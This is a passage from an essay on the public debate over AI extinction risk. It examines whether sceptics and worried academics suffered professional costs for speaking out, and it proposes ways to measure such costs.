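Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, whereas Pinker trusts safety engineering. Writing in the voice of Ayn Rand, Robbins also claims that the two men agree on policy, because both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban, but this overlooks that large difference. Neither man seems to have lost much by the exchange.

### Do sceptics pay a price?

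Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the AI industry set the terms of the whole debate. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a panic when the claims were old, and he is dismayed that reporters hardly asked where the claims had come from. His best example is from the BBC's *Newsnight*, where Hinton said that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god" instead of asking what it was based on.

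Ball's criticism of one interview is fair, but he is less fair to the two researchers when he calls them "mere foot soldiers", since Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research. He also attributes the fear to the industry's account of itself, which leaves out the academics who came to the same worry independently of any company.

Ball also discusses Emily Bender's complaint about the "sceptics box", in which journalists let a doomer explain AI and then give a critic one paragraph to object. The critic's expertise, for instance in how language works, never shapes the story. Researchers could test the complaint by counting how often and how early each kind of expert appears in articles, but nobody seems to have done so for coverage from autumn 2026.

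Sceptics had places to publish. Ball wrote for Prospect, Pinker appeared twice in Quillette, and Narayanan and Kapoor still had a large readership. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and puts it in the same category as an alien landing. Sceptics may have had less access to television, and one evening on CNN reaches far more people than a long essay.

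Mounk introduces Kaplan by assuring listeners that he is not the kind of sceptic who dismisses what AI can do. By 2026 a sceptic who seemed to deny that AI worked would have looked foolish, so it made sense to rule that out at the start. If Hadfield's disclaimer is evidence of a stigma against doomers, then Mounk's introduction is evidence of one against sceptics, though both may just be efforts to be clear.

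Gary Marcus says he was "constantly ridiculed" in 2022 and 2023 for calling generative AI overhyped, according to Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”*. That ridicule concerned how good the technology was, not existential risk, and it began before the backlash against doomers. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objects that a journalist writing about AI sceptics concentrated almost entirely on him. He also recalls that the New York Times Book Review compared a book warning of existential risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), to Scientology.

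Mother Jones reports that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds by late November. Social pressure could explain this, but so could new evidence alone. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Critics objected that Anthropic had redacted the most important data, and OpenAI, using richer data, soon reported a much smaller effect.

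Neither these sceptics nor the worried professors seem to have lost posts or grants over their views on extinction risk from AI. On the public record, academics on both sides have been insulted and sometimes misrepresented, and a company employee faced worse personal attacks than any of the professors did.

### People who kept silent

Nearly everyone in these cases was unusually well protected. Hinton was retired, Bengio and Russell had secure chairs, and Pinker is one of the best-known professors in America. Coxon could expect to find well-paid work elsewhere. People with less protection may have considered the same risks and said nothing, in which case they would not appear here.

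Speaking out can look much safer than it is when the academics most at risk stay silent. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that hostile colleagues seriously harm 2 per cent of tenured academics who speak publicly about extinction and 20 per cent of untenured ones. If 100 tenured and 5 untenured academics speak, the expected number harmed is three, two tenured and one untenured. An observer would put the risk at about 3 per cent, but an untenured researcher deciding whether to speak would face a risk of 20 per cent. Untenured researchers would be right to keep quiet, and their silence would keep the number of victims low.

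The public record can also overstate punishment. Reporters look for conflict, so they would probably write about a young professor who lost her job for warning about AI and ignore a hundred who gave the same warning and got promoted. Organisations that worry about extinction would also have good reason to publicise such a case. After three years they have no well-known example from academia, which is modest evidence against frequent, open punishment. It is hardly any evidence against quiet punishment, because a candidate who fails to get an interview seldom learns why.

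Researchers could partly test whether speaking out harmed academics' careers by studying the assistant professors who signed the extinction statement in May 2023. They signed publicly, before they had tenure and before the backlash, and many will have faced a tenure decision by now. Each could be matched with a colleague who did not sign but was in the same field, at the same stage and had a similar publication record. The study would then compare how many in each group got tenure, grants and invitations. The comparison would be imperfect because people who sign may be more confident or better connected than those who don't. But most of the records already exist, and the study would not depend on anyone's willingness to complain.
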